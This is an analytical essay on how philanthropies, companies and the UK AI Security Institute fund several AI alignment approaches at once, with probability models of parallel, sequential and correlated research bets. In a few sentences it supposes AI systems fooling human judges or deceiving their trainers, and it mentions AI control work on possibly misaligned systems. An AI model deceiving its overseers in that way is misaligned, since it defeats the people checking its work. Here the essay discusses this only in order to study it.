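# Funding several AI alignment approaches at once while developers compete

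## Which approaches to alignment are being funded, and who pays?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's research body for AI safety, uses a definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that also requires systems to avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control.

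Today's leading systems are mostly language models. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives them most of their abilities, and then train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The second stage works imperfectly even now, and it relies on somebody being able to judge whether an answer is good. UK AISI warns that methods that suit current models may not work once systems are more capable and act more on their own. Researchers have proposed many additions and replacements, but nobody knows which, if any, would work, so some funders back several at once. An approach here is one line of alignment research with its own method and assumptions, and a portfolio is the set of approaches a funder supports at the same time.

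The companies that build these systems face competitive pressure, which is the loss a developer expects if a rival gets ahead while it waits. This pressure can lead to premature release, in which a developer releases a system, or starts using it internally, before finishing the tests it had planned or acting on their results. Some researchers inside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI complain that commercial pressures already outweigh safety concerns, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

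When does funding several approaches make a safe outcome more likely? When does competition lead developers to release before they finish testing? If they do, does funding safety research still help, since a method that works is not much use if the developers who need it have already released without it?

### Seven approaches

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, picked seven approaches to represent the main families of work on systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The seven don't cover the whole field, because they leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which try to limit the damage from an imperfectly aligned system.

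Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been in commercial use the longest of the seven approaches. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This assumes that the raters can recognise good work and that the second model captures what they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system does some or all of the rating, guided by a written list of principles (a "constitution"). This makes it cheaper to collect more ratings and to cover harder tasks.

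Three other approaches address the case where the system knows more than the person supervising it. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on the flawed judgements of a weaker supervisor and hope that the model ends up better than its teacher. In 2023 experiments, this happened on some tasks but not all. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The method rests on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces, hands them to weaker AI systems and combines the results. Developers then train a new system to match what the person and the assistants achieved together, and repeat the cycle with the new system as a better assistant. Supporters expect the result to be aligned because every new ability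 traces back to human supervision.

In representation engineering, researchers present a model with material about a concept such as honesty, record its internal activity, and look for a direction in that activity that tracks the concept. They can then strengthen or weaken that direction to change the model's behaviour without much retraining. The technique cannot work on a dangerous behaviour that has no stable internal counterpart.

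Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Such a system might speed up research or check the actions that more autonomous systems propose.

The seven approaches differ in how easily a company can adopt them, which has a lot to do with who pays. Both kinds of feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit the way companies already build models, as Dung and Mai point out. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, which is not how companies train models now. Scientist AI requires new designs and training methods. Human feedback also turns an erratic text predictor into a product that follows instructions, so companies would pay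 for it even if they had no interest in catastrophic risk.

### Who pays

Companies, philanthropists and governments all pay, and only the philanthropists publish figures that anyone can add up.

The big developers do not appear to publish what they spend on alignment, so the nearest substitute is a rough estimate of staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and puts their safety teams at under 5 percent of staff in the highest case and under 1 percent in the lowest. The only spending figure it gives is Google DeepMind's total for 2024, £1.3 billion. That figure leaves out most of the company's costs, including the computing for its Gemini models, and outsiders cannot work out an alignment budget from it. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists who spent about two hours on each topic, and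 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, funded their work.

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity. Alignment research is only part of the total, and the funder does not report it separately.

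For the other philanthropic funders the best available source is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses. The larger entries look like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | in line with the funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
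| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | a guess, from $130M granted so far and a plan for $1B across all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | the funder's job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | the middle of an announced $20–40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | an estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | a fund that opened in 2026 |

Four smaller funders each give $10 million a year or less. The digest's entries total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little under three quarters of the total in the first year and about 56 percent in the second, and the three largest funders together account for around nine tenths in both. The figures behind these shares are uncertain. The digest lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, but the funder itself reports $351 million, which would lower its share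 to about 70 percent. The apparent fall in its share in 2026 depends on the entries for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which make up a third of that year's total and are among the least reliable in the table. The compiler also warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

The table lists more names than there are independent decision-makers. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving and, in part, Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was another of the first backers of Lightcone Commons. The funders also support some of the same groups. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. An approach that fails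 to convince a handful of grantmakers will have trouble finding philanthropic money.

Much of the new money goes out in very large grants. The biggest so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed AI debate. Under the terms in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing. The grant will fund several interacting research areas, all chosen by a single management, with AI systems doing part of the theoretical work. Resolution will also pass a small part of the money on to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of systems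 that may be misaligned. In a smaller grant, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after the first conversation.

Money may no longer be the tightest limit. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on what it does, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, extra funding will often go toward competing for the same researchers, and a funder who wants to add an approach has to find people who are not already working on another one. Resolution expects a further wave of donations through the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and after Anthropic goes public. Either source would tie the budget for checking AI systems to the market value of the companies that build them, and a downturn or a dispute could reduce funding for several approaches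 in the same year.

Companies also fund outside researchers directly, usually in small amounts and often with access to their own services. The AI company Thinking Machines, for example, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker platform (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

Public money looks modest beside all this. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave $20 million to a four-university institute for trustworthy AI. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes projects including safer drones and a certificate course for public health workers, so the institute's remit is much wider than alignment. Britain has the clearest public programme for alignment itself.

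### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from international backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that handles Canada's share, reported that the support included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon and up to $1 million from Canada, reserved for Canadian research.

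By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private donors had joined, and the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted teams worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, roughly one in thirteen of the original applications. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

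UK AISI aimed to fund a broad range of work, and the 60 projects draw on fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The three projects it chose as examples give a fair idea of the range.

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI. Its system records where web text came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to lower the risk of deception or hidden aims.
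- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems. They model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time. They also study what happens when designers decide what a system remembers and what it forgets, a choice that has no close equivalent with human employees.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Theirs is meant to follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this holds at a meaningful scale and whether it lets developers steer training away from simpler, misaligned solutions.

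These three projects have different aims. Only Scientist AI is a proposal for a whole safe system. The Stanford work would make other training methods more predictable if it succeeds, and the economists' work would help people write rules for systems that others have built. The count of 60 projects is therefore a poor measure of how many separate chances of success the money has bought. The five first-stage criteria do not include whether a proposal would fail under the same conditions as the others. UK AISI may well consider this informally, and choosing from many disciplines probably helps, but projects from different disciplines can still fail under the same conditions.

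In February UK AISI promised to open applications for a second round of the programme in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. Projects that need several years of support therefore cannot count on another round.

### OpenAI's reasons for paying outsiders

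OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the fund, a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI, a leading developer, argues for funding a portfolio of approaches. It says companies like itself are best placed for research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers may do better at conceptual and exploratory work that fits no company's plans. It also acknowledges that a fundamental breakthrough could change the alignment problem, and that today's dominant methods may not scale as it expects. In that case the world would need foundational and "uncorrelated" work from elsewhere. OpenAI concedes that nobody yet knows which approaches will last.

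The division of labour is plausible, and it fits the pattern of who pays for what. OpenAI's argument about uncorrelated work needs more support. The company notes that the fund covers fields from complexity theory to cryptography, but gives no evidence that the projects would succeed or fail independently of its own methods. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects are selected. Its money allowed the current round to support more projects that had already been vetted, at between £50,000 and £1 million each.

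### How many people work on each approach

The largest spenders keep their budgets private, so known spending is a poor guide to effort. Arb Research's staff estimates, given in full-time equivalents, are rough but useful. They date from 2025, before most of the large grants of 2026.

The survey estimates that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on repeatedly adjusting models based on their outputs, the category that covers human and AI feedback. Most are on the companies' own training teams, and much of their work could equally be called product development. Another 20 to 100 people work on steering models through their internal activity, the category closest to representation engineering. Weak-to-strong generalization has 2 to 20 people, and Scientist AI has 1 to 10. The same researchers appear in several categories, so the figures can't be added to get a total headcount. The estimates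 are also rough, and the upper end of a range is often five or ten times the lower.

Even with errors of that size, researchers are very unevenly spread across approaches. Five new researchers would have increased the number working on Scientist AI by at least half and the number working on feedback methods by less than one percent. This is the simplest argument for outside funders to support approaches that companies neglect. It doesn't show that those approaches are any good, since a field can also be small because most researchers who looked at it expected it to fail.

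## When does running several approaches at once raise the chance of success?

An approach with poor prospects can still deserve money, because it may work in the very case where the better ones fail. Suppose a funder backs n approaches, each with the same chance p of producing a method that works, and one success is enough. Suppose too that the approaches are independent, so that the failure of one gives no information about the rest. Each fails with chance 1 − p, all of them fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The nth approach makes a difference only if the n − 1 before it have failed, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With p at 10 percent the numbers look like this:

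| Approaches funded | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points |

Alignment approaches are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a system that can fool human judges could defeat both human feedback and debate. Shared weaknesses like this would make the true chance of success lower than estimates that assume independence.

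To decide when to stop adding approaches, a funder also needs the cost c of an approach and the value V of having a method that works, in the same unit. The nth approach is worth funding if p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹V is greater than c. If p is 10 percent, it is worth funding 22 approaches when success is worth 100 times the cost of one approach, and 44 when it is worth 1,000 times the cost. In this example, a tenfold increase in the value of success only doubles the number of approaches worth funding.

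Under this rule, a lower chance of success for each approach is a reason to fund more approaches, up to a point. If success is worth 100 times the cost of one approach, the right number to fund is 6 when each has a 50 percent chance of success, 22 at 10 percent, 32 at 5 percent and 35 at 2 percent. Below 1 percent, the right number is zero, because even the first approach costs more than its expected return.

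### Splitting a fixed budget

The stopping rule assumes that a funder can find new money for each approach. Often the money for a new approach has to come out of an old one, and then each approach's chance of success falls as the number of approaches rises. Let p(b) be the chance that an approach works if it receives an amount b, and define

h(b) = −ln(1 − p(b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is a convenient way to measure progress because the approach fails with chance e to the power −h(b). Independent chances of failure multiply, so the values of h add up. If a funder splits a budget B equally among n approaches, they all fail with chance e to the power −n·h(B/n). The best split is the one that makes n·h(B/n) as large as possible, and it depends on the shape of h, starting from h(0) = 0.

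If h is linear, so that h(b) = kb, then n·h(B/n) equals kB whatever n is, and splitting the budget does not change the chance of success. Each further instalment of money then has the same chance of success, given that the earlier ones failed. Ten instalments that each have a 10 percent chance give an overall chance of 65 percent, whether they all go to one approach or to ten.

If h is concave, early money on an approach achieves more than later money, so splitting the budget helps. If h is convex, later money achieves more, so splitting hurts. Later money may achieve more because the early money goes on recruiting a team and building tools. In an extreme case, an approach has a minimum scale, so h stays at zero until spending passes a threshold, and a funder who gives every approach less than that gets nothing from any of them.

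Which shape fits alignment research? There is a good reason to expect concavity, which is that nobody knows whether a given approach can work at all. Say an approach is viable with chance v, and that if it is viable, money produces success at a steady rate k. Then p(b) = v(1 − e⁻ᵏᵇ), and the slope of h works out as

h′(b) = k · v e⁻ᵏᵇ / (1 − v + v e⁻ᵏᵇ).

The fraction after k is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the approach is viable given that the funder has already spent b on it without success. It starts at v and falls as spending rises, because each unsuccessful year is some evidence that the approach is not viable. The next dollar spent on it is therefore worth less than the last one, while an untried approach still has its original chance of being viable.

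*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models nearly the same situation, in which a researcher divides limited effort among many possible approaches, any of which may be invalid. In the model, the approaches look identical at the outset, as compounds do in a large drug screen. Funders do see differences among alignment approaches, which matters for the dispute below.

A worked example shows how much splitting the budget can raise the chance of success, and how quickly a minimum scale can cancel that gain. It assumes that spending the whole budget on one viable approach would succeed 95 percent of the time. In the last column, each approach also needs a tenth of the whole budget as a start-up cost before it makes any progress.

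| Approaches sharing the budget | Every approach viable | Each viable with 30% chance | 30% chance, with start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 41.2% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 46.8% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 49.8% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 51.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 55.5% | 0% |

Without start-up costs, splitting the budget among more approaches always raises the chance of success, but the second approach adds about 13 percentage points, while going from five to ten adds only about 4. With start-up costs, the chance is highest with three approaches, and starting ten would use up the whole budget.

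In both columns with doubt, the best amount to spend on each approach is the b that maximizes h(b)/b, which doesn't depend on the total budget. A richer funder should therefore fund more approaches at about the same amount each. In the last column, doubling the budget gives a 63 percent chance of success if the money funds six approaches, and 57 percent if it all goes to the original three. This assumes that there are further approaches of equal promise and people to work on them.

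Some efforts do need a minimum scale to be useful, though the closest recent measurement is only an analogy. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes AI agents that improve their own harness, the instructions and code around the language model. When the improvement budget was split among four parts of the harness, the agents succeeded on 65.7 percent of a set of household tasks, barely above the 64.2 percent they managed with no improvement. Each part got too few trial runs for the agents to learn anything useful. Spending half of that budget on the most promising part alone raised success to 76.1 percent. Spending the full budget on the same part gave 72.4 percent, a gain at the edge of statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On a second set of tasks, in online shopping, concentrating the budget on one part achieved nothing because that part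 had no recurring failure to fix. The recommended strategy relies on a small test to identify the right part before most of the budget is spent, and alignment funders have no such test.

### All at once or one after another

A funder can also start each approach only after the previous one has failed. This saves money, since an early success makes the later attempts unnecessary. With ten approaches that each have a 10 percent chance of success, the overall chance is the same 65 percent as when running all ten together, but the funder pays for 6.5 approaches on average instead of 10.

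Testing approaches one at a time can save money, but it takes longer, and a deadline can make the saving worthless. If each approach has an independent 10 percent chance of success and takes three years to test, and a dangerous system will arrive in six years, a funder testing one at a time gets two attempts and a 19 percent chance of success. Running five approaches, then five more if the first five fail, gives a 65 percent chance within the six years, and the funder pays for about eight approaches on average. Running ten at once gives the same 65 percent chance after only three years, which leaves time to test another ten if those fail and raises the total chance to 88 percent. A deadline limits the number of rounds, so the funder has to run more approaches in each round to compensate.

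Economists worked out much of the answer for military aircraft. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, it is quite uncertain which alternative is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. His 1961 journal version gave the example of a fighter plane whose prototypes each cost $10 million and take 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of turning out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60 percent chance of turning out to be a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. If several designs are good, the Air Force picks one of them, and if none is good, it finishes a poor one.

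Building one prototype costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average, while building two costs $88 million and takes 50.8 months. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the cost to about $91 million. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, building three prototypes is cheapest overall.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, pointed out that Nelson had left out a sequential plan, in which the Air Force would build one prototype, drop it if it proved poor, and try another, up to three times. That plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, and takes 65.7 months. It saves $7.6 million compared with building two prototypes in parallel but takes about 15 months longer, so building two in parallel is better if finishing a month sooner is worth more than about half a million dollars.

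The fighter example is an easier case than alignment in two ways. Even the poor design eventually flies, whereas every alignment approach might fail, and 20 months of testing reliably tells good designs from poor ones. The lesson about stages still applies to alignment. Nelson argues for parallel work in the early, cheap part of a project, where a little money removes a lot of uncertainty. In Scherer's account of nylon, DuPont synthesised 81 compounds in 1934 and took only five into further experiments. When time is short, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends running more projects and spending faster on each, which is affordable only if somebody can raise the budget.

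Scherer also calculated how many attempts to schedule when each has only a 1 percent chance. In his main example an attempt costs $1,000, a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and the discount rate is 6 percent. He let the funder spread the attempts over one to four yearly rounds and found the most profitable number for each plan:

| Rounds | Attempts if all fail | Chance of a success | Expected time |
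|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

The stopping rule above gives the same 108 for a single round. Moving from one round to two raised profits substantially, and further rounds added little. This holds even though Scherer assumed that nobody learns from a failed attempt. The total number of attempts mattered much more than how the funder spaced them, which suggests that a rough schedule will do for an alignment funder if the overall number of approaches is about right.

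His earlier work also covers timing. If each project has a 5 percent chance of success and the funder wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods, the cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The funder starts fewer projects early on in the hope that one succeeds quickly, and more as the deadline approaches. If some projects are more promising than others, they go first. The case for working in sequence is stronger when later projects can learn from finished ones, and the case for working in parallel is stronger when projects running at the same time can learn from each other.

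The discussion so far has assumed that all successes are equally valuable. Scherer dropped that assumption in a simulation that modelled projects as darts thrown at a board of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, against an average payoff of about $7,000, the best plan was to throw 100 times and probably more. When the cost was close to the average payoff, the best number fell to between 15 and 40, and the results became erratic because a few huge payoffs dominated them. Unequal payoffs may describe alignment better than simple success or failure, since one method might reduce the danger slightly and another might nearly remove it. Scherer warned that a single organisation's throws may cluster around its favourite techniques and so hit the same payoffs twice, which may also be a problem for alignment because it has only a handful of large funders.

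In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) describe a parallel strategy as one that keeps two or more approaches going until a clear choice is possible. Besides hedging against a bad outcome, it gives the manager better information and keeps options open, which none of the formulas above capture. Using studies of real projects and a simulation of the manager's choice, they found that managers could collect the cost and benefit data needed for this choice, and suggested that ignoring the data was expensive. Alignment funders know what their grants cost, but there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that an approach will work.

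The case for parallel funding is weakest when it comes to information. In *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, Sommer and Loch compared two strategies for innovation: selectionism, in which a company pursues several approaches independently and picks the best at the end, and trial and error, in which it pursues one and keeps changing course as it learns. They simulated projects as a search across a rugged landscape, where the team looks for high ground but can see only what is nearby. In some simulations the team also faced factors it didn't know existed, which the paper calls unforeseeable uncertainty.

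When all the relevant factors were known, more complex projects justified more parallel trials. Unforeseen factors could reverse this result, because the trials became less informative as complexity grew. A team that can't tell which trial is best gains little from running more of them. If the team also couldn't test its ideas in a realistic setting, trial and error did better than selectionism, which means running several trials in parallel and choosing the best.

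Alignment seems to meet both conditions. Researchers can't yet test a method on systems far more capable than today's, and few would claim to know every way such a system could go wrong. Sommer and Loch's result therefore counts against funding ten teams, leaving them alone for five years and picking a winner, but much less against funding ten teams that report often and can change direction. Trial and error is also difficult here, because a team can only correct errors that it notices and survives.

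Some recent evidence on adjusting the mix as the money runs down again comes from AI agents. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that runs research projects automatically and divides its effort between testing new plans and developing promising ones. A policy that adapted this balance to the remaining budget averaged 0.537 on six tasks, compared with 0.502 for spreading effort uniformly. Two policies with a fixed balance scored 0.507 and 0.452, so a badly chosen balance did worse than spreading effort uniformly. The differences are small, and the adaptive policy came first on only three of the six tasks. The agents also received a score at the end of each task, which is much better feedback than alignment researchers get.

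### The dispute among funders and researchers

People in AI safety have argued for years, usually without formulas, about whether to spread effort across approaches or concentrate it. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) made an early case for spreading. She argued that different teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows the design, algorithms or objectives of future AI systems. Some teams assume that future systems will resemble today's, which favours experiments on current models, and others don't, which favours theory. Teams also differ over whether to write down what a system should avoid or let it learn this from data, and over whether to build one unified system or many parts that check one another.

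Krakovna judged a line of research by whether it covers reasonable assumptions that nobody else is exploring. She used this standard to defend the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. She also suggested that funders might filter proposals for quality and then choose by lottery among those that pass.

In terms of the formulas, Krakovna argues that doubt about viability makes h concave, and that a funder should look for approaches whose viability depends on different facts. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover how much to spend on an unpopular assumption, and what counts as a reasonable assumption has changed since 2017. One commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a 2026 forum post, argued that people used to expect general AI to require deep insights into intelligence, but computing power and data turned out to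 be enough. If that's right, the chance v has fallen for approaches that start from a theory of intelligence, and a portfolio should shift accordingly. Another participant replied that the difficulty of theoretical work is no reason to expect experimental work to succeed.

AE Studio, a company with an alignment research team, describes its strategy on its website as taking "many shots on goal": each neglected idea has a small chance of being the one that matters, and trying enough of them makes success far more likely. This is the formula for independent approaches, and the result depends on p, each idea's chance of success. If p is 1 percent, twenty ideas give an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and an even chance takes 69. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time staff work on this agenda. Fifteen people can't run 69 projects at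 once, so the plan depends on testing ideas quickly and cheaply and dropping the bad ones. AE Studio says it gives researchers engineers, management and computing for that purpose. This is Nelson's strategy, and it works if a quick test can tell a promising idea from a dead end.

AE Studio's website also states that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives. The figure probably comes from a survey that Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop ran for the company and reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). About 125 alignment researchers answered, nearly all recruited through a post on one forum. They generally didn't think the field was on track or that existing research covered the plausible approaches well.

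The same people were most enthusiastic about tests of model behaviour and studies of what happens inside models, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, where the survey places most neglected approaches. The survey therefore supports the view that gaps exist, but respondents also expected little from the work that would fill them. Berg and colleagues attribute the low enthusiasm to a preference for work with quick and visible results. They may be right, but AE Studio stands to benefit from that interpretation, and the answers are now more than two years old.

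The most practical argument for concentrating on fewer approaches is that there aren't enough good people. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that the world had perhaps 300 alignment researchers, against 100,000 people working on making AI more capable, and said that hardly any of the 300 were working on the core of the problem. A commenter on the 2026 post puts direct alignment work at a few hundred people. If people are the limit, the budget in the formulas is researcher-years instead of dollars, and the same results hold. The start-up cost becomes the months a researcher needs to learn an unfamiliar approach. With a fixed pool of researchers and high start-up costs, the best number of approaches can be as low as three, as in the last column of the table, however much money is available.

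The benefit of running several approaches at once depends heavily on whether the pool of researchers can grow. Moving a specialist in debate to another approach loses months of experience. Paying economists or mathematicians who would otherwise not work on AI safety adds to the total research effort instead of splitting it, and they will often be more useful on an approach close to their own field. This is the best argument for a programme like the Alignment Project, which drew on many disciplines. It is weaker for a funder who would staff a new approach with people from an existing one.

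Grantmakers are scarce too, which is the main argument for regranting, in which a funder lets many other people give away part of its money. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, since any one grantmaker knows a limited set of people and fields. In other words, a grantmaker's attention has diminishing returns (h is concave in it). This is plausible, but the claim comes from a funder with a stake in regranting and isn't backed by measurements. Regranting also doesn't relieve a shortage of researchers, and regrantors who know the same people may all fund the same approach.

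Funding more approaches may also lower their average quality, because the best get funded first and each addition is worse than the last. The formula still works if each approach is given its own chance of success. Five approaches with chances of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent have a combined chance of 27 percent, compared with 41 percent for five at 10 percent, and the fifth adds 1.5 points instead of 6.6. If success is worth 100 times the cost of an approach, the fifth is still just worth funding, but a sixth with a 1 percent chance isn't.

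Lower quality is therefore a reason to stop sooner. Whether it's also a reason to move money back to the favourite depends on how much has already been spent on the favourite. Suppose the favourite began with a 30 percent chance of being viable. In the earlier example, spending half the budget on it without success lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If money produces progress equally fast on both, the next dollar is then better spent on a newcomer with a 10 percent chance of being viable. This reasoning depends on failure being visible. Funders may continue to overrate a favourite that keeps producing encouraging results but hasn't been tested on the hard cases.

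Another argument for concentrating funding is that developers can only use a method that is mature enough to fit into the way they build systems. Human feedback has reached that point, but Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that debate and iterated amplification would require larger changes to training. An approach contributes only if it works and developers adopt it. The chance of adoption probably rises with spending on tools, tests on large models and staff who can help a company install the method, which makes h more convex.

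Suppose, for example, that the chance of developers adopting a working method is 60 percent if the budget funds one or two approaches, 40 percent if it funds three, and 20 percent if it funds five. Using the last column of the table, the chance of getting a method that works and that developers use is then about 17 percent for one approach, 24 percent for two, 17 percent for three and 8 percent for five. Even with these fairly harsh assumptions, the adoption argument lowers the best number of approaches from three to two, and doesn't justify funding only one.

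The argument for concentrating funding is weaker if funders can wait to pay for an approach's full development. Showing that an idea works on a small model costs much less than making it ready for a company's largest one, so a funder can test many approaches and then develop only those that succeed. That takes two rounds of funding, and a funder who expects dangerous systems within a couple of years may have time for only one. Much of the dispute over whether to spread or concentrate funding is probably a disagreement about how much time is left.

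The calculation also treats each method's chance of adoption as independent, but the same few companies decide whether to adopt each one, under the same competitive pressure. If those companies would refuse any method that slows them down, all such methods would fail together, however widely funding is spread.

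## How often would the approaches fail together?

A shared failure is a condition that would defeat several approaches together, such as a company refusing to use any method that slows it down. Shared failures can remove most of the gain from funding more approaches, even when each approach still looks as promising on its own.

Suppose again that each approach has a 10 percent chance of producing a method that works. This time they all depend on one assumption, for instance that people can still judge the work of a system more capable than themselves, and that assumption has a 30 percent chance of being true. If it is false, every approach fails. If it is true, each approach has an independent one-in-three chance of working, so its overall chance is still 10 percent. The chance that at least one of n approaches works is then 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ).

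| Approaches funded | Chance of a success if independent | Chance of a success with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 29% |
| 20 | 88% | just under 30% |

Adding more approaches cannot raise the chance of success above 30 percent. The tenth approach adds a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 3.9 points if the approaches were independent. If success is worth 100 times the cost of one approach, the funder should stop at 6 approaches, compared with 22 if they were independent. If it is worth 1,000 times the cost, the funder should stop at 12 instead of 44.

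It can therefore make sense to fund an approach with much worse odds if it doesn't need the assumption. For a funder with five approaches in the table's last column, a sixth of the same kind adds 1.3 points, while an unrelated approach with only a 2 percent chance of success adds about 1.5 points.

Spreading the same five approaches over two assumptions also helps. If three rely on one assumption and two on another, and each assumption has an independent 30 percent chance of being true, the chance of at least one success rises from 26 to 34 percent. If the two assumptions can't both be true, it rises to 38 percent, because the second group can then succeed only in cases where the first cannot. Following Krakovna's advice that teams should work under different assumptions would provide this kind of hedge. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*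 that basic research sometimes has only one right way forward and nobody knows which it is, so projects may even be negatively correlated. If exactly one of ten equally likely approaches is right, funding five gives a 50 percent chance of including it, and funding all ten guarantees it.

A funder might also test the assumption before paying for the approaches that need it. A cheap and conclusive test would leave the chance of success at 26 percent, but the funder would pay for the five approaches only 30 percent of the time. Researchers can already test some assumptions, such as whether people judge debates well on questions with known answers. Others, such as whether a much more capable system would deceive its trainers, are hard to test before such a system exists.

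### Finding one method and stacking several

So far we have assumed that the funder is looking for one method that works. A developer can also use several methods on the same system so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, which engineers call defence in depth. The arithmetic is similar, but these methods have to work together, whereas a funder looking for a single method can support incompatible ones.

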